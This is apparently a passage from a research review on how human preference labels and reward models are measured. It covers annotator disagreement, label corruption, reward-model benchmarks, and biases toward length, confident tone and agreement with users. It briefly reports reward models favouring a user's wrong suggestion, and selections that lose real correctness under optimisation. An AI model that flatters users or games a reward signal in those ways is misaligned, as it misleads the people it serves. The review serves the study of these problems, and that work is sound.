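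People showed a similar preference when judging legal advice, but it is harder to interpret. In *Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers* (2024), participants who didn't know the source of the advice were more willing to act on a language model's than on a lawyer's. The model's prose was more complex, averaging 72 on a readability index compared with 57 for the lawyers'. Participants may have taken complexity for quality, but the experiments didn't control for complexity. The preference would also be an error only if the lawyers' advice was better.

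Comparing crowd ratings with expert ratings of the same text is a more direct test. Researchers often measure agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when agreement is perfect, 0 when it is no better than chance, and negative when it is worse than chance. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) compares ratings of summaries on four criteria, including consistency, or whether a summary's claims match the original text. On consistency, the crowd's median rating had an alpha of −0.35 with the experts' ratings, compared with 0.65 for the language model Gemma 3. The crowd also failed to separate the four criteria, so its ratings may reflect a single general impression.

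An alpha of −0.35 doesn't necessarily mean that crowd workers prefer inaccurate summaries. They spread their ratings more evenly over the scale than the experts did, which can lower alpha even if both groups would pick the same summary from a pair. But crowd workers also had low agreement with human coders in text classification. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) repeats the classification from 14 published papers, using 20 texts from each. Crowd workers agreed with the original human coders at an average alpha of 0.199, compared with 0.329 for language models, and the models were closer to the coders in 11 of the 14 papers.

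Crowd workers also disagree with one another. For *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of whether AI assistants respect users' control over their own decisions, 468 crowd workers assessed 900 responses. A typical worker's agreement with the average of the others, measured by alpha, was 0.320. When the researchers read cases where the crowd and a language model disagreed, they tended to side with the model. They suggest that the workers may have lacked knowledge or time, but they can't tell from their data which explanation is right.

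A tool that runs computer code can do part of the checking for annotators. *BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a site where users run two anonymous models' programs and try out the results before voting. Running a program exposes faults that a user might miss in the code, such as a button that does nothing. Zhuo and colleagues had no comparison group of people who voted after only reading the code, and they rely on older studies for the claim that such readers often misjudge it. They did make this comparison with language models as judges, and most of the models agreed with the users' votes more often when they also saw the results of running the code. Users who run a program could still miss a fault that appears only with unusual input.

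### Disagreement among experts

Experts with plenty of time still disagree. The professionals in GDPval agreed with one another 71% of the time, about as often as InstructGPT's contractors, though their comparisons were much harder. They also cared about appearance. When they preferred a human professional's work to GPT-5's, the main reason was GPT-5's formatting errors.

Agreement between annotators also doesn't prove that their judgement is right. In *Agreement Is Not Quality* (2026), human coders and language models labelled text with themes, and an independent expert then chose between their labels without knowing the source. For some themes, the human coders agreed closely with each other, but the expert preferred the models' labels because both coders had applied the theme too narrowly. Another expert might have preferred the coders' labels.

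*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on whether a chatbot's response met a stated criterion. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the 29,511 cases. Little of this disagreement arose because some physicians were stricter than others, since a physician's identity accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in judgements.

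Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases when a prompt lacked context or had ambiguous wording, compared with 13.2% when the prompt was clear. When the medical question was unsettled, they disagreed on 13.4%, hardly more than for clear prompts. A developer could therefore reduce some disagreement by supplying the missing details. But these differences between prompts explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and no other factor in the study explained much more.

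The unexplained part could be stable differences of opinion about particular cases, or chance. No physician judged the same case twice, so the data can't show which. Borgohain and Mariathas cite an older study in which pathologists looked twice at the same biopsies. For atypia, a borderline category of abnormal cells, they repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

Experts agree more on visible traits than on inferred ones. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025), three experts rated 200 conversations on 21 questions. In each conversation, one person describes a problem and another offers support. The paper measures agreement with weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. The experts' median kappa was 0.77 on whether the supporter gave practical advice, but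 0.29 on whether a reply communicated an understanding of the other person's feelings. *What Users Cannot See* (2026), which also concerns emotional support, reports a similar spread. Agreement between its two experts was 0.80 on soothing and 0.40 on endorsement, two of the paper's three constructs.

In Kumar and colleagues' study, the experts agreed more with one another than with the crowd, with median kappas of 0.58 and 0.33 across all 21 questions. The crowd's average rating was higher than the experts' on 18 questions. In 48% of the conversations that the experts found dismissive, at least one crowd worker saw validation or understanding. Crowd workers received an hour of training for one set of conversations, but it didn't close the gap.

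The crowd wasn't necessarily wrong when it disagreed with the experts. On six of the nine questions that the people who had asked for support also answered, their ratings were closer to the crowd's (median kappa 0.33) than to the experts' (0.11). Kumar and colleagues point out that politeness may inflate both the crowd's ratings and those of the people who had asked for support. Still, if the aim is to make the person feel understood, the experts' theory of empathy isn't obviously the right standard.

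Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* that expert disagreement often reflects legitimate differences in judgement. Nine experts scored 438 business proposals on qualities such as technical validity, innovativeness and market size. The researchers then tried to get a small language model to reproduce each expert's scores. Giving the model the expert's own written criteria made its predictions worse for seven of the nine experts. Lin and colleagues suggest that much of the experts' knowledge is hard to put into words, and that the stated criteria may be explanations made up afterwards. But they tested only one small model, and it may simply have used the criteria badly.

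Lin and colleagues also had experts rescore some proposals after about three months. Only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, and the others moved by one point. The sample may have been as small as eight scores, so this estimate is weak. If it is even roughly right, much of the disagreement between experts comes from inconsistency in each expert's own scoring rather than from settled differences of opinion.

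The best evidence on the mixture of mistakes and differences in ordinary preference data comes from an older study. *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao and colleagues, 2024) compared the labels in HH-RLHF with the choices of eight high-scoring reward models. About 26% of the labels matched the choices of three models or fewer. Because the reward models had also learned from preference data, the researchers asked three people to relabel 160 pairs and explain their choices. Plain mistakes accounted for 64% of the cases where the relabellers overruled a label that all eight models had rejected, but only 2% of the cases where the relabellers disagreed among themselves. Most of those disagreements came from different criteria, different thresholds for applying them, or questions that depend on taste, such as where to go on holiday.

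### Swapped choices and corrupted labels

Psychologists have long suspected that people often construct a preference when asked for one, instead of reporting one they already had. In a 2005 experiment, researchers asked people to choose between photographs of faces and then secretly swapped them. Most participants didn't notice, and many explained why they liked the face they had rejected.

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether annotators notice when the response they chose is swapped for the one they rejected. Fifty Prolific participants each compared 20 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF. After some choices, a new page showed the chosen response and asked for a reason. For four of the 20 pairs, the page instead showed the rejected response, under a heading stating that the participant had selected it. Participants reported only 9% of the 200 swaps. One participant justified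 a response they had rejected by praising its specific and accurate information, although it contained factual errors.

Participants didn't report 91% of the swaps, but this doesn't mean that 91% of labels are arbitrary, because the swap came after they had chosen, when they could no longer see the two responses side by side. In about a third of all swaps, the participant's explanation described the response they had originally picked, so they still had some memory of their choice. The experiment shows that many annotators don't hold their preferences firmly enough to notice a reversal, and that a written reason isn't good evidence of what decided a choice. Wu also reports that the participants' choices matched the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, which is another sign of instability.

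Wu then tested how much wrong labels matter to a reward model by reversing a random share of the 160,800 training labels in HH-RLHF. Wu measured signal by the average margin, which is the difference in score between the chosen and rejected responses in a separate test set. The margin halved with 16.3% of the labels reversed for a model with 86 million parameters, and with 32.6% reversed for one with 2 billion. Accuracy, the share of test pairs that the model puts in the right order, changed little. For the smaller model, it fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of the labels reversed, 2.5 with 20% and 4.5 with 30%.

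The Bradley–Terry formula explains most of this contrast. If a share c of the labels flips at random, a response that really wins with probability p appears to win with probability

p(1 − c) + (1 − p)c

With c = 0.3, a true share of 73% becomes 59%. The gap in score shrinks from 1.0 to 0.37, but the same response stays ahead. Accuracy depends only on the order, so the smaller gap barely affects it. Best-of-n selection also depends only on order, so halving the margin doesn't halve the usefulness of the reward model.

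Random flips do hurt in practice, because a real dataset is finite and weaker signals are harder to learn. Wu used the corrupted models for best-of-n selection, with the uncorrupted model as the judge, and found that the benefit shrank as corruption grew. It disappeared at 50%, where the labels are random. Even then, the corrupted model's scores for its own selections kept rising with n, so a developer watching only those scores would have thought the responses were steadily improving. The scores weren't random either, since they had a rank correlation of 0.39 with response length.

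The effect of wrong labels depends heavily on which ones are wrong. When Wu reversed the 30% of labels with the smallest margins, the resulting small model disagreed with the uncorrupted one on 40% of test pairs. Reversing a random 30% led to disagreement on only 20%. Wu argues that close calls influence a reward model most. Annotators' preferences are probably weakest on these pairs. Missed errors also distort labels systematically. In the detection model with s = 0, annotators who overlook the error all vote for the more polished answer, so the order changes and collecting more labels can't restore it.

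### Help for annotators

One remedy is to help annotators check responses. In 2024, OpenAI tried this with CriticGPT, a model that critiques other models' code. According to Jain and colleagues, CriticGPT outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than the model alone. Researchers had also tried debate, in which two models argue opposite sides in front of a human judge. Debate helped only when the debaters had information that the judge lacked.

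Jain and colleagues tested which parts of an assistant's output are useful. They collected 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers, with gold labels from high-quality raters. Crowd workers judged 75.1% of the sentences correctly, or 80.6% by majority vote. An AI rater that searched the web, quoted evidence, reasoned about it and gave a verdict reached 87.7%. On the 280 sentences where the AI rater was least confident, its accuracy dropped to 60.5%, below the human majority's.

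The researchers then gave different groups of workers different parts of the AI rater's output for these hard sentences. Search results and quoted evidence raised individual accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%, the only significant improvement among the nine kinds of help. Workers who saw only the evidence did better than unaided workers when the AI's verdict was right (79.3% against 71.3%) and no worse when it was wrong.

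Workers who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict were about 85% accurate when the AI was right. When it was wrong, they did significantly worse than people with no help, and the two effects roughly offset each other. Showing workers opposing arguments, as in a debate, neither helped nor hurt. Preference annotators who over-rely on the same assistant in this way share its mistakes, so their errors no longer cancel when a developer combines their votes.

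Xu and colleagues found the same pattern in a wider range of tasks. For 122 questions on which GPT-5-mini had low confidence, they showed people the model's two most likely answers with short explanations. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, close to the model's own 37.7%. The gain was 17.4 points where the model was right and a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where it was wrong. People tended to settle on the first suggestion, even when the second was correct.

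Another approach is to break the question into parts and ask people only about those on which the model has low confidence. In Xu and colleagues' study, this raised accuracy by 25 points on the long reading texts and by 10 points on questions that involved searching for facts, but lowered it by about 42 points on graduate-level science. Each figure comes from a small number of questions. The approach made no difference on questions about whether an AI was behaving deceptively. The model had divided up the topic of the conversation, such as gardening, and none of the resulting questions covered whether anything looked suspicious.

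Practice and time may improve accuracy more than any assistant does. When Jain and colleagues returned to their pool of workers for a later round, unaided accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. The researchers credit practice, but the extra time workers took may explain some of the gain. They spent about 4.6 minutes per sentence, averaged across aided and unaided groups, compared with 2.4 minutes in the first round. The evidence display no longer helped workers in the later round, and the full output with verdicts and confidence scores made them less accurate than working alone.

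Developers can also let the AI decide the cases where it is confident and send the rest to people. In Jain and colleagues' study, this reached 91.3% accuracy when the people saw evidence, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. In Xu and colleagues' study, it added only 0.4 points, too little to distinguish from chance. People were right and the model wrong on just 8.9% of the questions in that study, and the model's confidence predicted poorly which ones those were.

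A developer who can't make annotators more reliable can try to allow for their limits. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* proposes adjusting the Bradley–Terry model for how well an annotator's choices are likely to match their true preferences. In a test where annotators were likely to be unreliable, the adjusted model gave more weight to factual accuracy than standard methods did. The adjustment depends on a good estimate of reliability. Xing's theorems imply that this estimate can't come from the votes alone, so the developer needs something else to calibrate it, such as a sample of gold labels.

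## How reward models are probed and what they respond to

A reward model outputs a score without an explanation. To find out what it has learned from its labels, researchers test it on responses whose quality they have established independently, edit a response to see how the score changes, or examine the calculation that produces the score.

### Tests with known answers

Malik and colleagues built RewardBench 2 in 2025 from 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them previously unpublished questions that people had put to chatbots. In five of its six parts, a reward model scores one good response and three bad ones, and it passes if the good one gets the highest score. A model that guessed at random would pass 25% of the time. The sixth part, Ties, contains questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A reward model should score every correct answer above every incorrect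 one without strongly favouring any of the correct ones.

The table gives results for two 8-billion-parameter reward models from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, one built on the language model Qwen3 and the other on Llama 3.1. The last column is for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general language model that Malik and colleagues used as an LLM judge by prompting it to compare or grade the responses.

| Part | Prompts | How the researchers told good from bad | Skywork (Qwen3) | Skywork (Llama 3.1) | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
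|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Two language models had to agree | 79.9 | 84.6 | 75.5 |
| Precise instructions | 160 | A program checked the text | 50.0 | 66.3 | 61.9 |
| Mathematics | 183 | Majority vote among answers, then a manual check | 77.0 | 77.6 | 89.8 |
| Safety | 450 | A language model applied rubrics, then a manual check | 94.0 | 96.7 | 88.1 |
| Focus | 495 | Bad responses answered a slightly altered prompt | 96.4 | 98.4 | 80.5 |
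| Ties | 102 | Manual check | 72.9 | 81.2 | 81.1 |
| Average | | | 78.4 | 84.1 | 79.5 |

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Llama-based model leads the benchmark's leaderboard, but only about five points separate the top five models.

Both Skywork models do worst on precise instructions, such as answering without the letter u. A short program can check that rule perfectly, but a reward model has to judge it in one pass over the text. The Skywork models do best on focus, where the bad responses miss the point of the question.

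For the factuality scores, Malik and colleagues counted a response as accurate or inaccurate only when two language models independently agreed, and they spot-checked the results. Some of the inaccurate responses came from a model they had told to make subtle errors. A score of 79.9 therefore means that the reward model usually detects errors that two other language models also detect, but it provides little information about errors that all three models would miss.

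Deliberate errors may also be easier to spot than natural ones. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) used natural errors instead. It took questions from five tests with checkable answers, sampled 32 responses to each question from the same language model, and paired correct responses with incorrect ones. The paired responses tended to look alike because they came from the same model, and reward models often failed to tell them apart. ArmoRM, an 8-billion-parameter reward model from 2024, picked the correct response 71% of the time in mathematics, 57% in graduate-level science and 54% in programming, compared with 50% for guessing. The best reward model in the study averaged 69% over the five tests.

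A baseline that chose between programs by length alone picked the correct one only 31% of the time, so a reward model that favours longer answers would do worse than guessing on these programs. Frick and colleagues also used each reward model to pick the best of up to 32 programs. For many of the models, the share of correct picks eventually fell as the number of candidates grew. Gao and colleagues had found the same pattern when they measured quality with a reward model. Frick and colleagues used unit tests instead, so the fall they found was in actual correctness.

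RM-Bench, another benchmark from 2024, tests whether style can outweigh an error. It pairs a correct response with one that contains a subtle error, and it varies the style of both. In some pairs the correct response is plain and the incorrect one is polished, like the two answers about the Suez Canal. A reward model that mostly responds to polish will get these pairs wrong, even if it does well when the correct response is also the more polished one.

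*RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares reward models' results on RM-Bench and the original RewardBench. SteerLM-RM-70B scored 88.8% on RewardBench but 52.5% on RM-Bench, where guessing would score 50%. ArmoRM dropped from 90.4% to 67.7%, and its RM-Bench results varied widely between qualities, from 53.1% on code to 92.4% on safety. Not all of the drop is due to style, since the errors in RM-Bench are also subtle. Chen and colleagues trained a model to list the differences between two responses and mark each as material or superficial before choosing between them. It scored 76.1% overall but 63.2% on code.

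### From test scores to trained models

Reward models that score higher on a benchmark usually also improve a language model's responses more when used for best-of-n selection. Malik and colleagues generated 16 responses to each prompt from seven standard tests and used 113 reward models to select among them. A reward model's average score on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with the average quality of its selections. Of the benchmark's six parts, factuality was the best predictor of that quality.

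Reinforcement learning gave a different result. Malik and colleagues trained the same language model separately with each of 17 reward models. Before this training, it averaged 54.1 on nine tests. Very weak reward models produced weaker language models, but reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good ones, with averages close to the 60.3 that direct preference optimisation had achieved with the same preference data.

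Some of the highest-scoring reward models hardly helped when used to train a language model. Results dropped sharply when the reward model and the language model had different starting points, or when the reward model had been trained on a different set of prompts. A plausible reason is that the language model's responses change during training, so the reward model can end up scoring text unlike its training data. In best-of-n selection, by contrast, the candidate responses are the same regardless of which reward model is used.

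Frick and colleagues had earlier found that, among top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench were associated with worse results after reinforcement learning, as judged by Arena users. Developers can therefore use a benchmark to identify a bad reward model, but they can't rely on it to rank the good ones.

### Edits that change one feature

A benchmark doesn't show why a reward model got a pair right. To test for specific biases, Fein and colleagues made minimal-edit pairs, in which the two responses differ in only one respect. They tested three Skywork-Reward-V2 models, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, and an older one built on the language model DeBERTa.

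To test for length bias, Fein and colleagues collected a correct and an incorrect answer to each of a set of school mathematics problems, both averaging between 170 and 185 words. A language model then expanded the correct answer to about 477 words. A reward model that responds only to correctness should prefer the correct answer equally often in either form. The DeBERTa model did no better than chance on the short answers but usually preferred the long correct answer to the incorrect one, so its apparent skill came from a preference for length. Several newer models had the opposite bias and were more likely to prefer the incorrect answer when the correct one was long. Their developers had chosen training data to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues conclude that this can overcorrect.

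To test the effect of expressed confidence, they compared "The answer is ..." with a version that began with an admission of uncertainty. Ideally, a wrong answer should score higher with the admission, but all five reward models scored it higher without. When only the correct answer included the admission, accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. This tests only one way of expressing uncertainty, and a reward model might score an answer with a more specific doubt differently.

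Moving the correct answer to another position in multiple-choice questions also changed the results by 2% to 28%, depending on the model.

These biases appeared to be simple enough to remove from the model's internal representation. Just before it computes a score, a reward model represents the response as a long list of numbers, or vector, h. Fein and colleagues averaged the vectors for hedged answers, subtracted the average for direct answers, and scaled the result to length 1 to get a direction p. They then removed that direction from every response:

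h′ = h − (p · h)p

The reward model computes its score from h′ instead. The edit reduced the bias against uncertainty in all five models, and similar edits reduced length bias and, in most of the models, position bias. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by less than one point.

Removing a bias doesn't necessarily improve the selected answers much. When the reward models chose among 64 answers to new mathematics problems, the edit nearly eliminated the correlation between score and length, but the share of correct selections rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%. The correlation was already small before the edit, averaging 0.076.

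Agreement with the user was harder to fix. Fein and colleagues took questions on which a reward model had scored the right option highest and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The reward models then preferred the user's wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. Missing knowledge can't explain this, because the same model had scored the right answer highest without the suggestion. Removing the direction for agreement reduced agreement with correct suggestions as well as wrong ones.

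The remaining bias concerns which language model's writing a response resembles. Fein and colleagues calculated how probable each of 4,800 responses was under ten language models. For each language model, they subtracted the typical value for the other nine and correlated the result with the reward model's score. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual language models. Reward models apparently reward or penalise the styles of particular language models. Unlike the edits, this comparison can't fully separate style from content, because some language models may write better answers.

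### Many features at once

Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, looked for the features that best account for a reward model's scores across the whole of HH-RLHF. GPT-4 Turbo marked each response for 19 features. Two of them, helpfulness and harmlessness, were qualities that the labels were meant to teach. The other 17, such as eloquence and positive sentiment, were ones that a reward model might pick up by accident. The researchers then fitted

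score = a + β₁f₁ + β₂f₂ + ... + error

where a is a constant for each prompt, and each f is 1 if the response has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. Each β is the number of points that a feature adds when the others stay the same.

They fitted this formula to a reward model before and after its training on HH-RLHF. After training, the model's scores ranged from about −8.5 to 6.2. The β for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81, so the model still rewarded eloquence, but less than before. The β for harmlessness rose from −0.85 to 2.09, so the human labels had evidently taught the model to reward harmlessness.

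Even so, the trained model scored the rejected response higher in 26% of pairs. In 8% of all pairs, it had agreed with the annotators before training but disagreed afterwards. GPT-4 Turbo's judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness matched the annotators' choices in 86% of the pairs where the reward model agreed with them both before and after training, but in only 34% of the pairs where it disagreed both times. The annotators may have mislabelled some of those pairs, which would fit the relabelling results of Yeh and colleagues. But two language models can share a bias, so their agreement doesn't prove that the annotators were wrong.

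When Revel and colleagues had responses rewritten in a more positive tone, the reward model disagreed with the annotators more often. The regression itself can't establish causes, because if harmless responses also tend to have some trait that isn't among the 19, the β for harmlessness will include part of that trait's effect.

### Inside the model

A reward model processes text in a series of layers. To find how early the model's preference takes shape, *reward-lens* (2026) measures how far through the layers the difference between two responses' scores first reaches half its final size. In an earlier Skywork model with 32 layers, this happened about 90% of the way through, whichever quality was being tested. In ArmoRM, it happened earlier on average, and the point at which it happened varied much more between pairs.

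Even when a preference appears late in a model's layers, the late layers may not be necessary. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents SARM, a reward model trained on a Skywork dataset that uses only the first half of a language model's layers. In Malik and colleagues' results, a version of SARM averages 73.8 on RewardBench 2, slightly above the 73.1 of a first-generation Skywork model that uses all its layers.

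SARM's main purpose is to make the score easier to explain. SARM uses a sparse autoencoder, as Movva and colleagues did, but applies it to the model's own internal state and with a much longer list of features. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the list has 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are active at once. The score is a weighted sum

r = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + ...

where z is how strongly a feature is active and w is a weight learned from preference labels. A developer can therefore see which features raised a score, and can change the weight of one without affecting responses in which it is inactive. Zhang and colleagues adjusted some safety-related features in this way and shifted the scores of the responses they were targeting, with little change elsewhere.

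GPT-4o described what the passages that activated each feature had in common. One feature with a positive weight responds to calculations and programming, and another responds to ethical considerations such as privacy and respect. Zhang and colleagues describe positive features as reflecting qualities such as factual accuracy and technical competence, but the calculation feature could just as well reward text that looks technical, whether or not the calculations are correct. Testing this would require correct and incorrect calculations that look alike.

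ArmoRM takes another approach and gives its internal scores names in advance. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, trained it to predict 19 ratings, including helpfulness, correctness, honesty and safety. These ratings came from datasets that scored responses individually, not from pairwise comparisons. For each prompt, a second network decides how much each output should count, and it learned these weights from pairwise preferences. The final score is

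R = g₁(r₁ − λ₁v) + g₂(r₂ − λ₂v) + ...

where each r is one of the named outputs, g is its weight for that prompt, and v is the output for verbosity. Wang and colleagues found that most of the outputs rose with verbosity, so they chose each λ to remove that correlation.

An output's name describes what the developers wanted it to measure, which may differ from what it learned to measure. In 2026, one researcher tested whether each output alone could predict which response people had chosen. To pass, an output had to score the chosen response higher in at least 65% of pairs, with a statistically significant difference. On 800 pairs from HH-RLHF, only 1 of the 19 passed. On the original RewardBench, 17 passed, and on pairs built from HelpSteer2, a set of human ratings, 18 did.

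The outputs were the same each time, so the reason must lie in the data. The helpfulness output matched the human preference in only 43% of the HH-RLHF pairs. Many labels in that dataset record which response was less harmful, and when the request is harmful, the preferred response is usually the less helpful one. The 800 pairs were also the first in the file, not a random sample, so one kind of label may have dominated. An output can measure a quality well and still fail to predict choices that people made for another reason.

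The researcher therefore built further pairs from HelpSteer2 in which one quality differed by at least two points on a five-point scale and the others by no more than one. The verbosity output now chose correctly in 95% of pairs and the complexity output in 86%, though the complexity result came from only 35 pairs. The helpfulness and correctness outputs reached 67% and 65%. Their scores had a correlation of 0.94 on HH-RLHF, so a developer who wanted to reward correctness separately from helpfulness would gain little from having both outputs.

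These results are provisional. Some output names in the audit, such as "engagement" and "depth", aren't among the 19 that Wang and colleagues list, so the researcher may have mislabelled some outputs. Mislabelling wouldn't change how many outputs passed on each dataset, and the near-perfect result on verbosity suggests that at least that name is right. But HelpSteer2 is a fairly easy test for ArmoRM, because it rates the same five qualities as HelpSteer, one of ArmoRM's training datasets.

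### Knowledge the labels did not supply

A reward model usually starts as a language model trained on far more text than any annotator could read. This can make it more accurate than the annotators whose choices it learns from.

Suppose annotators catch a factual error 30% of the time and otherwise choose at random. They then prefer the correct answer in 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 65% of comparisons. If the language model already represents whether a statement is true, the reward model can learn to score true answers ln(0.65/0.35), or about 0.62 points, higher. It then adds those points to every true answer it correctly classifies, including in comparisons where annotators missed the error. It therefore always scores the correct answer higher when two answers are otherwise equal, although annotators chose the correct one only 65% of the time.

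This depends on how the language model represents errors. Suppose half of the errors are wrong dates, which annotators never catch, and half are contradictions, which they catch 60% of the time. The average is still 30%. If the model represents both simply as false statements, it learns to penalise both by 0.62 points. If it represents them separately, it penalises contradictions by 1.39 points and wrong dates by nothing, because correct dates won only half the time. Both reward models learned from identical labels, so a developer can't tell from the labels alone whether the annotators' skill at catching one kind of error will carry over to another.

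A reward model's behavior depends on the language model it starts from as well as on the preference labels. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from different language models on the same preference data. In mathematics, reward models based on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 beat those based on Llama models ten times as large, and the choice of preference data made no consistent difference. Qwen models are also strong at mathematics themselves. The data mattered more for factuality, where preference data from the Tulu 3 project gave better results, and for safety and focus, where data from Skywork did.

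In the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model scores higher than the 3-billion one on both factuality (84.6 versus 76.2) and safety (96.7 versus 93.1). The safety gain is smaller partly because the safety score had less room to rise. A larger model may also learn more from the same labels, so the comparison doesn't show that the factuality gain comes only from having more facts available.

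Some of the most direct evidence that reward models use outside knowledge comes from a test in which they should not have used it. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when a user asks what a document says and the document is wrong. If the document gives 1896 as the year the Suez Canal opened, a faithful summary should report 1896, perhaps with a separate note that the date is wrong. An unfaithful summary might change the year to 1869 without saying so.

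The researchers wrote 940 documents that presented a claim as the conclusion of a large study. For each document, they used fixed templates to write a faithful and an unfaithful response, once as a summary and once as an answer to a question. The templates kept length, tone and fluency the same. They then scored the responses with the reward model from Tulu 3, a set of openly released language models. The table shows most of the categories.

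| What the document asserts | Comparisons | Faithful response scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| A political or ideological position | 204 | 98.5% |
| A historical or moral judgement | 204 | 96.1% |
| Incorrect mathematics (harder problems) | 282 | 95.7% |
| Incorrect mathematics (other problems) | 110 | 84.5% |
| Scientific misinformation | 104 | 68.3% |
| Health and safety misinformation | 104 | 50.0% |
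| A claim that contradicts a known fact | 104 | 23.1% |

Overall, the reward model gave higher scores to responses that were faithful to the document. But when the document contradicted a known fact, the unfaithful response scored higher in about 77% of comparisons, by an average of 1.06 points. Nothing in the document showed that the claim was false, so the scores must have reflected knowledge from elsewhere. That knowledge more likely came from the original language model than from preference training, which is unlikely to have covered each of these facts.

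The same tendency would help a user who wanted to know when the canal opened, but it harms one who wants to know what a source says, for instance to check it for mistakes. The mathematics results suggest that the reward model draws on factual knowledge in some cases and not others. It may have failed to detect the incorrect steps, or it may have treated them as part of the text to be reported. The scores can't show which.

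When Zahraei and colleagues repeated the test with real model outputs instead of templates, the preference for faithful responses disappeared for safety-related documents, including the health and scientific misinformation. They explain that the models' unfaithful responses were often fluent, well-organised corrections, which the reward model rewarded for their quality.

It is harder to say what these results imply about human preferences, because many of the reward models learned partly or mainly from AI labels. The model that Revel and colleagues studied learned from human choices in HH-RLHF, but ArmoRM learned from both human and AI ratings. Five of its outputs learned from HelpSteer, which 200 annotators in the United States had rated, and five from ratings by GPT-4. Five more, on computer code, learned from a dataset that also used an LLM judge. Wang and colleagues kept the human ratings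 of correctness separate from GPT-4's ratings of truthfulness because the two followed different written criteria. The Skywork-Reward-V2 models learned from both human and AI labels.

The Tulu 3 preference data came mostly from GPT-4o's ratings. GPT-4o has extensive factual knowledge and would catch many errors that a crowd worker would miss. Training on its labels could therefore have made the reward model favour true statements more strongly than training on human labels would, even if the reward model's factual knowledge came from the original language model. A reward model built from the same language model but trained on human choices might have the same knowledge and give it much less weight.

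## Factual accuracy in human votes

To measure how much people's choices reward accuracy, researchers need people's judgements of a set of responses and a separate check of the facts in them. A reward model's score on a factuality benchmark isn't enough, because the reward model's knowledge may come from the language model it started as. Two studies collected both kinds of data and reached apparently opposite conclusions. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, found that factual errors did little to lower people's ratings. Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, found that accuracy affected people's votes more than any other factor measured in the study.

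### Ratings that gave factual errors little weight

Hosking and colleagues listed ten ways a response can fail, whatever the task. It can be harmful, ungrammatical, repetitive, irrelevant or badly formatted. It can refuse a reasonable request or step outside a chatbot's role, for example by offering to make a phone call. It can also contain a factual error (a false claim about the world), an inconsistency (a claim that misreports the prompt) or a contradiction (two claims in the response that can't both be true).

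The researchers collected 900 responses (news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides) from four language models and from human writers. One group of crowd workers marked whether each response contained each type of error, with instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. A second group, who never saw the list of errors, rated the responses from 1 to 5 by whatever standards they thought important. When the error-checkers also gave overall scores, their scores followed the errors more closely than the second group's did.

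Hosking and colleagues then predicted each response's average rating from its errors:

predicted rating = a − w₁e₁ − w₂e₂ − ... − w₁₀e₁₀

Here each e is 1 if the crowd marked that error and 0 if it didn't, and each w is the number of points that the error takes off the score. The weights come from Lasso regression, which shrinks all the weights and sets a weight to zero if it adds too little to the prediction. Six of the ten errors kept a nonzero weight. Refusal had the largest, and factual errors and inconsistencies had much smaller ones, though the crowd marked factual errors in about 6% of responses and refusals in about 2%. The errors with zero weight were also the rarest, so the zero for harmful text doesn't mean that people tolerate it.

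The raters saw two responses at a time but scored each one separately, so their scores may not show which one they preferred. Someone who gives both summaries a 4 might still pick the accurate one if forced to choose. The result is therefore good evidence about people's general impressions but weaker evidence about preference labels.

The error marks may partly reflect crowdworkers' overall impressions of a response. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues included responses written for a different prompt. Crowdworkers marked more factual errors in these responses, although irrelevant claims are no more likely to be false and the instructions said to judge facts regardless of the request. The researchers suspect that people quickly decide whether a response is good and then find errors to match.

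### Errors hidden by a confident tone

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues tested whether a response's tone changes how many errors people find. They gave five language models hidden instructions to answer in one of four styles: authoritative, cautious, simple or complex. A fifth set of responses had no style instruction. Crowd workers marked the errors in 1,500 responses. Because the instructions could also change how many errors the models actually made, the researchers checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves. The table shows the share of responses with an error, excluding refusals.

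| Tone | Factual errors, crowd | Factual errors, researchers | Inconsistencies, crowd | Inconsistencies, researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

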